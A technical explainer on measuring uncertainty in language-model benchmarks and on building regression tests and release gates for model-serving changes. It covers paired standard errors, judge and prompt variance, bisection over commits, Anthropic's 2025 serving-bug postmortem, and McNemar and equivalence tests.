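Setting the temperature to zero can also change what a benchmark measures. In Miller's second example, x, the probability that a sampled answer to a given question is right, is spread evenly between one third and 1. Sampled answers are right two thirds of the time on average, but greedy (temperature-zero) answers are right on three quarters of the questions, those where x is above one half. Each figure is correct for its own way of running the model. If users will get sampled answers, the greedy score overstates the accuracy of those answers by about 8 points.

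When the model reasons at length, even the direction of the shift is unpredictable, because choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't necessarily lead to the most likely final answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds that greedy decoding can lock a long chain of reasoning into an early choice that is unrepresentative of the model's usual answers.

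All this assumes that greedy runs are identical, but on an ordinary server they often differ. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested a selection of reasoning methods and tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more.

Fixing the seed leaves the average score unbiased, because the model still samples from its normal distribution, but each question gets only one attempt, so the standard error stays at 3.5 points. Repeating the run with the same seed reproduces that one attempt, while a different seed would typically move the score by a few points even on the same 200 questions. A developer could therefore report an inflated score, either by picking a favorable seed or by using one unknowingly. The best of ten seeds would on average beat the model's true accuracy on those questions by about 4.4 points.

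Temperature zero is still the right setting for predicting the behaviour of a product that will itself use greedy decoding.

On short multiple-choice tests where the model gives its answer in the first token, a better way to eliminate prediction noise is to score each question by the probability of the correct token. A question on which the model gives the right answer a 60% chance then scores 0.6, whereas greedy decoding would score it 1. In the 200-question example, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, the same as with unlimited sampling. The method doesn't work for models that write out their reasoning first, because the probability of the answer then depends on which reasoning they happened to write.

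### Pooling repeated answers

Four answers to each of 200 questions are not 800 independent results. Pooling them as if they were gives a standard error of √(0.25/800), or 1.8 points, when the true figure is 2.5 points for questions like these and 1.4 points for these exact questions. More repetition makes the pooled figure understate the uncertainty about similar questions even further. With 100 answers per question, the pooled standard error would be 0.35 points, although the real uncertainty about similar questions could never fall below 2.0 points.

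Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this error on real data. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, ran each problem five times with each of two prompts, and used LeetCode's own judge to mark the 15,840 resulting programs. For the typical model, pooling the runs gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99.

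With correct intervals, fewer of the models in a league table can often be told apart. Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the next one down by resampling whole problems, and could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level, including those among the top three models.

Questions that belong together cause the same trouble as repeated answers. MGSM, a multilingual maths test, contains 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. The evaluator takes each mark's deviation from the overall average, adds up the deviations within each group, squares the totals, sums them, takes the square root and divides by n:

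SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)² )

If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. Correcting for this in results from Anthropic's models raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP.

### Comparing two models

People mostly read benchmark scores to compare models, and a single run of each can easily misrank them. Potatmitis and colleagues ran every combination of model, reasoning method and task in their study 30 times. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the best method beat the second-best in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat the second-best in 88%.

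If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 77% win rate means the true gap is about 0.74 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce that standard deviation by a factor of √5, and the better method would score higher about 95% of the time on the same questions.

To judge whether a gap would also hold on other questions, the evaluator needs its standard error. When the models answered different questions, this is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When they answered the same ones, a paired comparison does better. It begins with the difference between the two models' marks on each question, whose variance is

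Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the paired standard error is √(Var(A − B)/n). In practice, the evaluator takes the standard deviation of the n differences and divides by √n. The covariance is usually positive, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and so the paired standard error is smaller. Miller calls this a "free" reduction, since it requires no extra answers.

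Splitting the variance into its two parts explains where the reduction comes from:

Var(score A − score B) = (Var(x_A − x_B) + (E[σ²_A] + E[σ²_B]) / K) / n

The data noise now depends on how much the gap between the two models' chances of success varies from question to question, so shared difficulty cancels out. The variances of the two models' prediction noise add up, because luck on one model's attempt is independent of luck on the other's.

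The table continues the 200-question example for two models of uniform difficulty. The correlation is between the models' chances of success on the same question.

| Standard error of the difference | 1 answer each | 4 answers each | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 5.0 points | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Same questions, correlation 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Same questions, correlation 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

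(Miller gives the case with a correlation of 0.5 and no prediction noise, and states that pairing cuts the variance by a third. The formula gives a half, so that looks like a slip in the arithmetic.)

Pairing alone helps only a little here because prediction noise dominates when each question gets one answer, and repeating the runs without pairing does not reduce the data noise. Combining the two methods can reduce the standard error from 5 points to less than 1 when the models are similar.

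Wang's measurements suggest that real models behave much like the bottom row. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models and many benchmarks, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the data standard error between two finished models was usually less than half the prediction standard error. It was about one sixth of the prediction standard error for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on the software bugs in SWE-Bench-Verified. In that experiment, a paired analysis of single answers gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging the marks over five successive checkpoints of each version raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

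HumanEval is a small benchmark, with 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, Wang calculates that their scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

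(These are thresholds for a result already in hand. A test has only an even chance of detecting a true difference that lies exactly on the threshold. To have an 80% chance, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, and anyone planning an evaluation should choose n and K with that figure in mind.)

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for interpreting other people's results. When each model gave one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy of either model and n is the number of questions. On 500 questions with both models near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points is not significant. The rule is empirical, and Wang suspects it holds because language models learn from similar data by similar methods.

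### Why a shared seed does not pair the attempts

Wang notes that fixing the seed only works on the exact same model. Giving two different models the same seed therefore doesn't make their prediction noise cancel the way shared difficulty does.

Both models would get the same random draws, but the token each draw selects also depends on the model's probabilities. Suppose two models share a vocabulary and are so similar that the same draw selects the same token 95% of the time. The chance that they agree on 100 tokens in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. After the first disagreement, they are continuing different texts, so later draws affect unrelated choices in the two answers. If the models have different vocabularies, even the first draw may select unrelated words.

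Two nearly identical models might produce matching output for long enough to make their comparison somewhat more precise on short answers. On longer answers, the evaluator should expect the random variation in the two models' scores to be independent, and reduce it by averaging over repeated runs.

### How much repetition can help

Zhou and colleagues seem to contradict Wang. They conclude that, on their programming problems, even unlimited repetition would narrow a confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model.

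Their limit follows from the variance formula. Going from one answer per question to infinitely many reduces the variance by a factor of 1 + E[σ²]/Var(x). For the typical model the factor was 1.34, which narrows the interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. In Miller's uniform example the factor is 3 and the interval narrows by 42%. The reduction was much smaller for the programming problems because few were of middling difficulty for any given model. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

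Zhou and colleagues calculated this limit for a single model's score, where the full spread of difficulty counts as data noise. Wang measured differences between two models, which cancel the shared part of that spread. The two results are compatible. With Zhou's typical figures, prediction noise is 0.34 times data noise in a single score. For a paired difference between two such models, the ratio becomes 0.34/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their chances of success. At r = 0.9, the ratio is 3.4, and unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the difference by 52%.

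Repeating runs was therefore nearly useless for estimating how good a model is at problems like these, but it could still be well worth the money for deciding which of two similar models is better. Zhou's limit also comes from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Prediction noise would normally be greater at higher temperatures, or with more problems that a model solves about half the time.

### Prompts and judges

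Each rerun of an evaluation uses the same instructions and the same judge, a second language model that marks answers when no program can check them. Another sensible wording of the instructions or another judge might have changed the score, and a standard error computed from reruns does not include that variation.

Messing proposes treating these choices as further sources of noise. Averaging over more wordings reduces the noise from wording, and averaging over more judges reduces the noise from judges, but adding questions reduces neither. A large benchmark can therefore produce a very narrow interval that misses most of the real uncertainty. In Messing's safety and political annotation examples, the ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that allowed for such choices, so the margins of error should have been two to three times as wide.

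The safety example used three judge models to decide whether each of 141 responses was safe. The responses came from four models given prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 17%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each judge accounted for 12%. Variation between repeated calls to the same judge contributed less than 0.5%.

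With those proportions, rerunning the judge is nearly a waste of money. Messing projects that three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single pass. Five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as a single pass and gain only another 5%.

These figures come from 36 prompts and one panel of judges, and 94% of the responses were plainly safe, so the percentages may not apply to other tests. They also depend on the claim being made. If a benchmark always uses the same judge and the claim is about what that judge would decide, differences between judges are not noise and Messing's method gives an interval that is too wide, although that judge may still be wrong.

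The extra variation can be much smaller when answers are scored with an answer key instead of a judge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Messing found that the wording of the prompt explained only 2.7% of the variance. Average accuracy still ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. On the full test of 14,042 questions, a 1.4-point spread like this would be larger than the standard error, which is only 0.3 points for a score near 85%. Messing's best plan for MMLU was to spend the budget on new questions first and on extra wordings once the questions ran out. For the same money, asking each question three times in the same words gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

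### What official guidance asks for

Three recent government documents deal with these questions, and none is binding. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. The centre's list of updates still showed no final version in early December 2026, so AI 800-2 should be cited as a draft.

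According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft names the same two sources of variation as Miller and Wang. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and warns that the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format. It treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want multiple runs to be a basic requirement, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail on the same tasks, so a developer can fix the problem, while the other fails unpredictably.

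In NIST AI 800-3 (final version, February 2026), Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, and to use a method that suits the choice. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks and recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. This method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions about the data.

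The third document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union that used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the network's first guidance on best practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* tells outside evaluators to:

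- run several trials per question and record how many;
- use a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of questions;
- report standard errors or intervals with every result;
- check a judge model against human markers on a representative sample;
- keep full logs, together with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

The checklist also warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because the provider batches requests. It leaves the number of trials and the statistical method to the evaluator, so someone could follow every item and still pool repeated answers. It doesn't cover tests of a model's safeguards or of its tendency to misbehave, and rare harmful outputs need different intervals anyway.

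### A model results line

A good results line gives the two models' scores, the difference between them and the uncertainty of that difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, prints the difference in points, a 95% interval, a p-value and the number of questions. The following invented example adds the information that repeated answers require. It uses the standard errors from the 200-question example, with four answers per question and a correlation of 0.9.

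> Model A scored 53.0% (SE 2.5) and Model B scored 47.5% (SE 2.5) on 200 questions, with four sampled answers per question from each model. Model A's score was 5.5 percentage points higher (paired SE 2.2, 95% CI +1.1 to +9.9). These estimates are meant to generalize to similar questions.

Had the evaluator ignored the pairing, the standard error of the difference would have been 3.5 points and the interval would have run from −1.4 to +12.4, which includes zero. (A release decision needs a further step, because the team must also decide how large a drop it would accept.)

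Several things have to stand beside the line for a reader to interpret or repeat it:

- How the evaluator computed the standard errors: from question averages, and by group if the questions come in groups, with the number of groups.
- The estimated data noise and prediction noise, so that the next evaluator can choose K without a pilot.
- The temperature and other sampling settings, the token limit, and the seeds if there were any.
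- The exact prompt, how many wordings the evaluator tried, and whether the score is an average over them or comes from one.
- The program or judge model that marked the answers, with its version and its rate of agreement with human markers.
- The model version, provider or inference engine, number format and hardware.
- How many models and benchmarks the evaluator compared in total.

The number of comparisons matters because a 5% threshold produces, on average, one false alarm in every 20 comparisons of equally good models. Chandrahas re-examined the published MMLU scores of nine models, which allow 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for that number, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were no longer significant, even with 14,042 questions.

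Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the developers published only total scores. A file of every model's score on every question would have allowed a paired test, which might have distinguished some of those neighbouring models. Anyone who later tested a tenth model could also use the file to compare it with the first nine question by question, without rerunning them.

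## Regression tests for changes that should leave outputs untouched

Engineers often change the software around a language model in ways that should not affect its answers. They refactor code to make it easier to maintain, replace the scheduler that decides which requests the server processes together, spread the model over different servers, or add a cache. A regression test for such a change runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and checks that the new one has not broken anything.

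A benchmark score is a weak test of whether a change left outputs untouched. If question difficulty is spread as in Miller's uniform example, a team needs about 26,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop. Comparing tokens is far more sensitive. If the old version always reproduces its own output, one differing token proves that something changed, with no need to justify a sample size or threshold. The comparison also catches faults that alter an answer without making it wrong.

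However, the old version often does not reproduce its own output. In Verma's rerun control, 0.86% of answers changed even though the set-up stayed the same. At that rate, an unchanged system would fail an exact test on 100 prompts 58% of the time (1 − 0.9914¹⁰⁰). An exact test therefore needs a system that gives the same output on every run, which on a busy server requires batch-invariant kernels.

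Sending one request at a time in a fixed order can also work, and it is usually enough for refactored code. It can't test a new scheduler, because scheduling only matters when there are several requests. With several requests, the new scheduler forms different batches, which changes the order of addition in ordinary kernels and produces slightly different numbers even if the scheduler is correct. Prefix caching causes the same problem because it also changes the order of addition.

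### Storing a reference and finding the first difference

1. Fix the prompts and the run record, which is the full list of model, software, hardware and settings needed to repeat a run. Verma's list includes some items that are easy to forget, such as the exact bytes of the chat template (the standard text wrapped around each message), the order of the requests, and what the cache already holds.
2. Run the old version at least twice. If the runs differ, find out why before testing anything else.
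3. Store the tokens of every answer, together with the probabilities of the chosen token and a few runners-up at each position. Keep all the digits, because rounding would hide small changes.
4. Run the new version on the same prompts and compare both the tokens and the probabilities.
5. If anything differs, find the earliest position where the probabilities disagree. This may come well before the first differing token.
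6. Give both versions identical text up to that position, save the output of each layer of the model, and compare the layers in order. Then compare the individual operations inside the first layer that differs.

Stored probabilities make the test much more sensitive. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that in bfloat16, 1% of top tokens changed, but about half of the score gaps did. At those rates, a 20-token answer would still match 82% of the time if positions were independent, so an engineer would probably miss the change by comparing only the text but would almost certainly find it by comparing the stored probabilities.

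The internal values in step 6 allow an engineer to explain a difference. Verma tested gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Five ways of batching the same prompt produced an average of 3.8 different texts. One plausible explanation is that small numerical differences changed the router's choices, but Verma had not logged those choices, so could not confirm it.

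Saving internal values can change the computation, for instance by preventing the software from merging several operations into one. An engineer should check that the difference still appears with logging on.

### Searching 1,000 commits

A commit is one recorded change to a program's code. Suppose an exact test passed last month and fails today, with about 1,000 commits in between. An engineer tests the version halfway through. If its output matches the reference, the fault came later; otherwise it was already there. The engineer then repeats this on the remaining half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests are enough to find the commit, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The version-control program Git has a command for this search, git bisect.

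Now suppose the test is a benchmark score that classifies each commit correctly 90% of the time. One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the commits, and later steps can't correct it, so all ten results must be right. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the engineer identifies the wrong commit in about two searches out of three.

Repeating the test at each step and taking the majority verdict helps, but it is expensive:

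| Runs at each step | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that the search succeeds | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 75% | 30 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92% | 50 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 97% | 70 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99% | 90 |
| 1, exact test | 100% | 100% | 10 |

Even the 90% test would need about 1,200 answers per run, assuming the same spread of difficulty as before and a fault that lowers accuracy by three points. The 90 runs would take about 110,000 answers in total, while an exact test with 100 prompts would take 1,000. Averaging the scores at each step discards less information than voting and reduces the 90 runs to about 60.

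These calculations treat the errors in repeated runs as independent. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) reports that at Google, where running every test on every commit is impractical, the accuracy of a search with reruns levelled off while the computation it required kept growing in proportion to the number of reruns. The paper proposes tracking the probability that each commit is to blame, and the probability that none is. Each test result updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so a misleading result makes the true culprit seem less likely without ruling it out. On more than 13,000 broken tests, this method found the faulty commit more accurately than ordinary bisection.

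Henderson and colleagues allow for Google's tests failing by accident but treat every pass as reliable. Model evaluations are harder because a broken version can also score well by luck. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) describes a tool that allows for both kinds of error. In one example, a test fails 80% of the time with the faulty commit and 20% of the time without it, and four commits are equally suspect. If the test fails on the second-oldest version, the probability for each of the two oldest commits rises from 25% to 40%, and for each of the two newest it falls to 10%. The tool can also estimate the failure rates as it runs, for a team that knows only that an evaluation has been failing more often.

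Such methods could greatly reduce the number of runs a noisy search needs, but it would still need more than an exact search. A verdict that is right 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits of information. Identifying one commit among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so even an ideal method needs about 19 runs on average to do it reliably.

An exact test has a different weakness in a long search. If one of the 1,000 commits introduced a new kernel that legitimately changed the last digits, the search may stop there instead of at the fault. The engineer then has to record a new reference after that commit and search the remaining commits. Running the exact test on every commit avoids the search, and this may be practical if the list of prompts is short.

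### The three bugs Anthropic reported in September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims to give users the same quality on all three. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

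The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how traffic was shared among servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected repeatedly. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

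The second problem began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third concerned the choice of the next token. Claude samples only from the most likely tokens, usually enough of them to cover 99% or 99.9% of the probability. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and had added a workaround. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different operations could therefore rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token could drop out of the candidates.

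In late August 2025, engineers deployed new sampling code that corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. Approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most likely tokens, sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected some requests to two other models.

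Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small group of users first. Its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic concludes that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could inspect, and the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. The company promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

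### What an exact comparison could have caught

Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss exact-match tests, but its description of the bugs gives some idea of what they could have done.

The corrupted output would have been the easiest to catch. A replay of 100 stored prompts with 500-token answers checks 50,000 positions. Anthropic does not give the rate of corruption, but if it affected one position in 10,000, the replay would include at least one case more than 99% of the time. With greedy decoding, the text would change only if the wrong token became the most probable one. Stored probabilities would reveal the fault earlier, because a Thai word can become highly probable only if the expected tokens become less probable. An error that large would stand out even if the optimisation also changed the last digits of every probability.

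The top-k bug would have been harder to catch because the new sampling code was partly meant to change which tokens qualified near the 99% or 99.9% cut-off, so sampled text could differ even if the code worked correctly. But those tokens don't matter at temperature zero, where output should have stayed the same except where tokens tied. Comparing greedy output with a stored reference could therefore have exposed a missing top token, but only if the engineers had tested the affected batch sizes with the debugging tools switched off.

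They could also have tested the top-k routine separately, by giving it many lists of scores at every batch size in use and comparing its top token with the one from a plain sort. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests" (tests of one small piece of code). His criticism is fair, but a unit test might have passed despite the bug, because the routine's behaviour depended on the operations around it. Testing the routine both separately and inside the complete program would have been safest.

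An exact comparison on individual servers would have missed the routing error, because each server could have reproduced its own reference perfectly while the router was sending requests to the wrong servers. A test through the live service might have caught the error with enough requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 100 independent requests have a 55% chance of including a misrouted one, and 500 have a 98% chance. The three kinds of chip would also need separate references, since their rounding differs. A simpler test would compare the router's decisions with the intended ones, for example by checking that every short request goes to a server for short requests.

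### When the last digits may change

A new kernel or type of GPU can be correct and still fail an exact test because it adds numbers in a different order. A bug fix can also fail such a test. Anthropic fixed the top-k bug by switching to an exact method and doing more of the arithmetic in 32 bits, and it warned that this might slightly change which tokens near the cut-off were eligible. An exact test on sampled text could have rejected the fix.

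After such a change, a team can record new reference outputs. But if engineers do this whenever a test fails, they will sooner or later store a bug as the correct answer. Putting refactoring and the new kernel in separate commits helps, because the team can then require the refactoring to match the reference outputs exactly and use a looser test only for the kernel commit.

The looser test uses a numerical tolerance, the largest difference the team will accept between a new value and its reference. A common form is

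|new − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

where r allows an error in proportion to the size of the value, and a prevents the limit from becoming impossibly strict near zero. Both versions have to process the same fixed text, because after one changed token they would be computing scores for different inputs.

To choose the tolerance, the team first measures harmless variation by running the unchanged model with different batch sizes and on every GPU type it supports. The number format also sets a lower limit, because a bfloat16 score of about 20 moves in steps of 0.125 and a tolerance of 0.1 would therefore require exact equality. The team then inserts deliberate faults, such as numbering the tokens from the wrong starting point, and measures how far the scores move. The tolerance should be larger than the harmless differences and smaller than those caused by the faults. If the two ranges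 overlap, no tolerance will separate them and the team needs a different measure.

For a new kernel, it is better to compare both the old and new kernels with a slower 32-bit or 64-bit calculation. The new kernel's outputs may differ because it is more accurate, and the team can accept it if its errors are no larger than the old kernel's.

A tolerance on the average difference can miss a rare, large error. An error of 10 in one score out of 50,000 raises the average difference by only 0.0002, so the team should also set a limit on the largest difference.

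Small errors are harder to notice when they all go in the same direction. Suppose the tolerance is 0.125 and a bug always lowers the score of the token that ends an answer by 0.1. Each comparison passes, but the model becomes about 10% less likely to stop at each point where stopping was already unlikely, so its answers get longer. Averaging the signed differences separately for important tokens would reveal this.

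Errors can also accumulate over many releases. If ten updates each move a score by slightly less than the tolerance, the score can end up almost ten tolerances from its original value. Comparing every version with both an old reference and the latest one prevents this.

A tolerance test on the model's scores also needs a separate check that the decoder picks the right token from them. Anthropic's top-k bug occurred after the model had computed its scores, so a test that compared only the scores could have passed every time while the software was discarding the best token. The earlier mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers was similar, because two operations could select different values as the largest even when the individual values were within any reasonable tolerance.

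### Prompts outside the test set

An exact match is evidence only about the prompts and conditions tested. If a fault affects one prompt in 100, a random set of 300 prompts will miss it 5% of the time. If the fault appears only under a condition that the test never creates, more prompts of the same kind will not reveal it.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes such a case. To save computation, the company had changed Claude Code to remove the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to remove it again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

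An exact test on fresh sessions would also have passed, since the new code did nothing until a session had been idle for an hour. To catch the bug, a test would have had to simulate the idle hour, continue for at least two more turns, and compare the conversation history sent to the model with what the engineers intended to send. That comparison needs no model output, so rounding and sampling cannot affect it.

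The team should choose some test prompts deliberately, rather than sampling them all at random from ordinary traffic. These prompts should exercise separate code paths, such as those for very long inputs, full and empty caches, interrupted tool calls, and batch sizes on either side of the point where a kernel switches methods. When the tests miss a new bug, the team can add the prompt and conditions that triggered it, with the corrected output as the reference.

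## Regression tests for changes that are meant to alter outputs

A new model version or an edited prompt is supposed to produce different text. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, changes the text as a side effect, and so do many provider updates to hosted models. An exact comparison of outputs would flag almost every prompt after such a change. The team needs to know whether performance has fallen by more than it agreed to accept.

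A test that decides whether a change can be released is called a gate. A statistical gate works as follows:

1. Set the margin, which is the smallest drop that matters, before seeing any results.
2. Run the old version against itself. This rerun control shows what share of marks change for no reason, and it checks the false-alarm rate. A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate should fail an unchanged version about one time in 20. (Five reruns can't confirm a rate that low, but they would probably expose a gate that fails one time in three.)
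3. Run the old and new versions on the same questions, with the same scorer and hardware.
4. Count the marks that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and calculate the drop and its margin of error.
5. Pass the change, fail it, or collect more data.

### Testing the marks that changed

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test (1947), which ignores questions on which both model versions got the same mark. If the new version is as good as the old one, each remaining mark is equally likely to have improved or worsened. Suppose 20 marks changed and 15 of them got worse. Under that assumption, the chance of 15 or more getting worse is 2.1%, so the drop is significant at the 5% level. If only 14 got worse, the chance would be 5.8% and the drop would not be significant.

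The researchers, who work at Amazon, applied the test to Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks.

| Compared with the original run | Marks changed | Drop in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command, run again | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Different type of GPU | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit format (FP8) | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored computation | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
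| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit versions changed nearly the same share of marks, but only one made the model worse. A rule rejecting any version with more than 5% of marks changed would have rejected both, and a rule ignoring drops of less than two points would have accepted both, as well as the 4-bit version.

Pooling the benchmarks can hide a fault that affects only one of them. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the benchmark with the largest standardized drop, using a threshold that accounts for picking the worst of six.

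With 4-bit weights in vLLM, the accuracy of a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, fell from 57% to 18%. The same weights did far better in another inference engine, so the researchers suspect a bug in vLLM rather than a problem with the weights. A regression gate tests the whole system, so a failure does not identify which part caused it.

### How many questions a gate needs

If a share f of the marks change and the team wants to detect a drop of d, the number of questions it needs is approximately

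n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Kübler and colleagues give 10% as a typical share of changed marks for a compressed model. At that share, the team needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 7,800 questions, to detect a one-point drop.

An unpaired test, which compares only the two total scores, needs many more questions. Its formula replaces f with the sum of the two versions' per-question variances, 2 × p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 85% accuracy this sum is 0.255, so each version must answer about 20,000 questions.

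| Marks changed | Questions to detect 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

The figure of 26,000 answers in the previous section came from an example in which a third of the marks change between any two runs. A team that cares only about drops can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and reduces 7,800 to about 6,200.

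Many teams have a suite of a few hundred questions and would like to block any release that loses a percentage point. On 200 questions, one point is two questions. If 10% of the marks (20) change between versions, an equally good version will lose at least two questions overall 41% of the time by chance. A version that is truly one point worse will also pass 41% of the time, so the rule is little better than chance at telling the two apart.

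Requiring statistical significance would reduce the false alarms, but at least 15 of the 20 changed marks would then have to be for the worse, a net loss of five points. With 200 questions, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it is about six points. A suite that small can't support a one-point gate, but it can catch a broken chat template or a badly damaged model, which may be all a team needs from it day to day.

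Repeating each question and averaging the marks helps when much of the change comes from prediction noise. Dropping questions whose marks rarely change also saves money. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama-3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, at a temperature of 0.3. On 5,604 questions, the mark was the same every time. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the marks that changed under 4-bit quantization.

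The remaining 14% call for caution because they include any questions that the old model always got right and the compressed one got wrong, which are the failures users are most likely to notice. A trimmed suite is useful for screening many candidate versions, but the final candidate should still be tested on the full suite.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose 11 answers get worse and 9 get better on a 200-question test. The score falls by one percentage point, which is far from statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.7, so the result is compatible with serious damage.

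A smaller test suite is less likely to show a significant difference, so a team that treats "not significant" as a pass can get any change through by running fewer tests. The preregistered plan for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) rules this out by committing not to "interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least the margin, rather than that they are the same, and checks whether the data rule this out. The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the claim that the new version is worse by the margin or more, and the other tests the claim that it is better by the margin or more. If the data reject both claims at the 5% level, the versions count as equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between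 minus the margin and plus the margin.

A release gate usually needs to test only for a drop in performance, since an improvement is no reason to block a version. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

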